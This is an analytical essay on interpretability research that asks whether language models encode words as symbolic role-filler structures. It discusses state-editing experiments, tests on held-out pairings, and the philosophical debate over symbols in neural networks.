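Changing "spy" to "astronaut" requires an edit at "spy" and at every later token, because all those states are assumed to contain the word. When the researchers edited only the token itself, replacing a filler worked almost as well as it did with the full edit, but changing a role worked much less often. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while structural information seems to be spread across the sentence.

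An edit that seems to change a grammatical role might only change the word's place in the sequence. Consider two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian shifts it from the fifth word to the eighth. In the first sentence it moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the model tracked only word order, the two edits would be interchangeable. When the task was to put such sentences into the present tense, each edit worked every time on its own kind of sentence and never on the other kind. The results were less clear with relative clauses instead of prepositional phrases. In the worst case, the edit for one kind of sentence worked on the other kind 39% of the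 time in one direction and 61% in the other, so word order may play some part too.

An edited state could still be one that the network never reaches, and McCoy and colleagues judge the edits by behaviour. But the state after changing "spy" to "astronaut" should match the model's state when it reads the sentence with "astronaut", so a researcher could measure the distance between the two.

### Pairs that the equation has never seen

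The edits would also work if the network had a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing. With enough dimensions, the equation can represent such vectors too, because *W* can map each pairing's grid to any vector. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without certain pairings and then tested it on them. They might, for instance, leave out every list with C in third place, while keeping lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The fitted equation can predict the missing pairing's vector if the network combines fillers and roles systematically, but not if each pairing has an unrelated vector.

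The baseline for this test is deliberately generous. Suppose a list contains *n* pairs that weren't used to fit the equation. We assume that the equation places all the other letters correctly and puts the leftover letters in the empty places at random. Only one of the *n*! possible arrangements is right, so the chance of success is 1/*n*!, which is 50% for two such pairs, about 17% for three and about 4% for four.

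The researchers checked the test on two networks whose structure they knew. One built its hidden states from tensor products, and the other gave every pairing its own random vector. The equation approximated both networks well when no pairs were missing. With pairs missing, it still worked for the first network but failed completely for the second. The equation can therefore approximate a network accurately even if the network has no systematic binding, so the results with missing pairs are the more important evidence.

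The equation clearly beat the baseline for all the small networks except the ordinary transformers that interleaved lists, and for all six of GPT-OSS-20b's tasks except arithmetic. On the examples used to tune the method, with two pairs missing, the equation reached 0.43 for arithmetic, below the baseline of 0.5, and at least 0.94 for the other tasks.

The arithmetic edits worked, but the evidence doesn't show whether the model binds digits to positions systematically. The researchers left out three of the ten digits from each position, so there may have been too few examples to fit the equation.

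Success in other tasks also depended on adding a penalty that discourages the equation from using more dimensions than it needs. For sentence states in three language models, accuracy on missing pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty is reasonable because it makes storing unrelated vectors harder, but a failure without it would have been little evidence about the network.

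These tests withhold pairs only from the equation, so they don't show that the network could handle a word in a position where that word never appeared during training. Earlier studies found that networks are often bad at this. For example, a network trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when the word appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations in the training data. Someone who finds a neat role-filler code should therefore test the network on new combinations before relying on it.

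### Why the idealised states were easier to read

Before turning to tasks, the researchers had studied whole sentences in seven language models. They guessed that a model's hidden state at a full stop contains the preceding sentence, and trained a separate decoder network to write out the sentence from that state alone. The decoder always succeeded on short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet".

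For more complex sentences, the decoder at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b got 71% exactly right from the model's real states and 96% from the equation's approximations. This is odd because the decoder had trained only on real states.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states have a role-filler structure with imperfections. The decoder learns to rely on this structure, but the imperfections cause it to make mistakes. The equation provides the same structure without the imperfections.

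The first part of this explanation is convincing, since the decoder could hardly read the equation's states so well if it relied on something else. But the equation builds a new state from the actual words and their positions rather than cleaning up the model's own. If the model's state has partly lost the seventh word of a sentence, the equation's state still includes that word in full. So the 96% score doesn't mean that the model's states contain 96% of the sentences intact.

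The imperfections may come from other information in the state rather than from the code for the sentence. A state at a full stop also has to help the model predict what comes next, and information for that purpose would act as noise for a decoder that only recovers the words. A precise code for the sentence, mixed with this other information, could therefore give the same result as an imprecise one. Because the decoder is a separate network, the comparison also doesn't show how the language model uses these states.

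### What the method leaves open

**The researcher chooses the roles.** DISCOVER tests these roles and doesn't search for better ones, though an earlier version of the method, from 2020, learned its own. The roles' names need as much care as any other label. In sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so the equation fits equally well whether we call the role "subject" or "second word". When the researchers varied the sentence structure, positions in the word sequence explained the states at full stops better than grammatical roles did, even with a decoder trained to write out a grammatical analysis. For the sentence-rewriting tasks, roles based on grammar did slightly better, and the edits to "popular" provide stronger evidence for them.

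**A richer set of roles can fit as well as a simpler one.** Suppose a network records only each letter's position from the left. Roles that combine position from the left with position from the right will also fit perfectly, because the equation can give the same vector to every role with the same position from the left. A good fit therefore shows that the roles contain enough information, not that the network distinguishes all of them. McCoy and colleagues suggest removing distinctions until accuracy falls, but they didn't do this, because they wanted to know whether networks use this general kind of structure, not exactly which roles they use. For the same reason, their results don't distinguish tensor products from several related schemes, all of which are special cases of the equation.

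**The method assumes discrete fillers.** The equation gives each word or digit one vector and always adds it at full strength. Those vectors can lie anywhere, so the vectors for digits could form circles or a helix. The equation also doesn't test what the network does at points between two fillers' vectors.

The substitution resembles the rounding test described earlier because it removes every difference between a real state and the equation's version of it. In GPT-OSS-20b, removing these differences hardly affected the answers, which is evidence that the model tolerates the differences on these tasks. A researcher could test the space between fillers by putting a mixture of them into one role. For a mixture halfway between cats and dogs, the subject's vector would be (2, 1.5). Tensor products allow such mixtures, and McCoy and colleagues propose extending DISCOVER to them.

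### Three views of symbols in neural networks

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about what they mean. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system uses symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that some of the best evidence for symbols in human minds has been people's ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, and argue that modern neural networks have similar abilities.

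Eliminativists think a theory of such a system should describe the network, and that symbols are at most a rough and dispensable summary. McCoy and colleagues quote a 2010 paper by James McClelland and others that calls symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". Implementationalists, following Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Limitivists hold an intermediate view, which Smolensky proposed in 1988, that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but match them only approximately in practice.

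McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism. Their argument against eliminativism is that symbols can't be dispensable if one can replace a network's hidden states with a symbolic equation and change its behaviour by editing the symbols. They also argue against implementationalism, because the edits worked about 90% of the time instead of always, and the decoder read the idealised states better than the real ones.

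The argument against implementationalism is the weaker of the two. Some edits may have failed because the equation's vectors were slightly wrong, not because the model only approximates a symbol system. The voltages in a digital computer vary too, but it still implements a symbol system because the variation doesn't affect what it does. An implementationalist can say the same about a network if its deviations from the equation don't affect its behaviour, and they had very little effect on the six tasks.

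An eliminativist can reply that the tasks were too easy. A short program could solve each of them perfectly, so it isn't surprising that a symbolic equation describes the states well. Much of language isn't like this, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the deviations might allow networks to handle its fuzzier parts. Repeating the substitution on ordinary text would test this, because the model should do noticeably worse if the deviations matter. Limitivists also need to make a more specific prediction. They could mean the limit of more training, larger networks, higher precision or less noise, and McCoy and colleagues don't choose between them. If the limit is network size, for example, the deviations should shrink as networks grow.

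A network could also have symbolic states without following symbolic steps. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, shows that a single linear transformation can compute a whole class of functions on symbolic structures. In the example with cats and dogs, multiplying the grid for "cats chase dogs" by this matrix exchanges the subject and the object:

(3, −1; 2, 1) × (0.96, 0.28; 0.28, −0.96) = (2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4)

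Semicolons separate the rows. The result is exactly the grid for "dogs chase cats", but we never took out "cats", stored it and put it somewhere else. We can describe the input and the output in symbols, but only the arithmetic describes what happens in between. So evidence for role-filler pairs isn't evidence that a network carries out a program's steps one at a time.

Smolensky also treats discreteness as something a network has to add. In his theory, a separate process pushes the activations towards the nearest pattern that encodes a valid structure, much as a counting network might round its count to the nearest whole number. Without this process, the output may fall between valid structures. DISCOVER doesn't look for such a process.

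McClelland also co-wrote the study of counting networks, which is more moderate than the 2010 paper. In it, Grant and colleagues recommend comparing networks with symbolic programs because this helps people predict and control the networks. But they warn against accepting symbolic rules as a complete account, and note that networks tend to follow simple programs in narrow tasks that lack the complexity of real experience. Their advice fits the evidence from GPT-OSS-20b well because it separates whether a symbolic description is useful from whether it is complete.

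### Near-discrete codes

How discrete a model's features are may also depend on which part of language they represent. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language is partly regular and partly messy. English verbs mark tense and prepositions don't, with nothing in between, but no rule says exactly when to use "fast" and when to use "swift". She thinks language models learn near-discrete codes for the regular parts and more continuous ones for the rest.

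Non-linear functions allow the same unit in a network to pass on small differences in its input or almost ignore them, depending on where the input lies. The sigmoid, for example, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Raising its input from 0 to 0.5 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.62, but raising it from 5 to 5.5 changes the output by less than 0.003.

Most of Boleda's evidence concerns grammar. In one translation network, altering a single neuron changed the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados", including the article and the adjective. Discreteness also varied within grammar, since tense was more concentrated in particular neurons of the same network than gender or number.

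However, Boleda counts a code as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construct. This definition, which she acknowledges is fuzzy, concerns where the code is and what it affects. A single neuron could meet it while carrying a fully graded quantity. The role-filler codes in GPT-OSS-20b might not meet it, because every edit changes the whole hidden state. To show that gender is discrete in the translation network, a researcher would also have to test the neuron at values between those for feminine and masculine.
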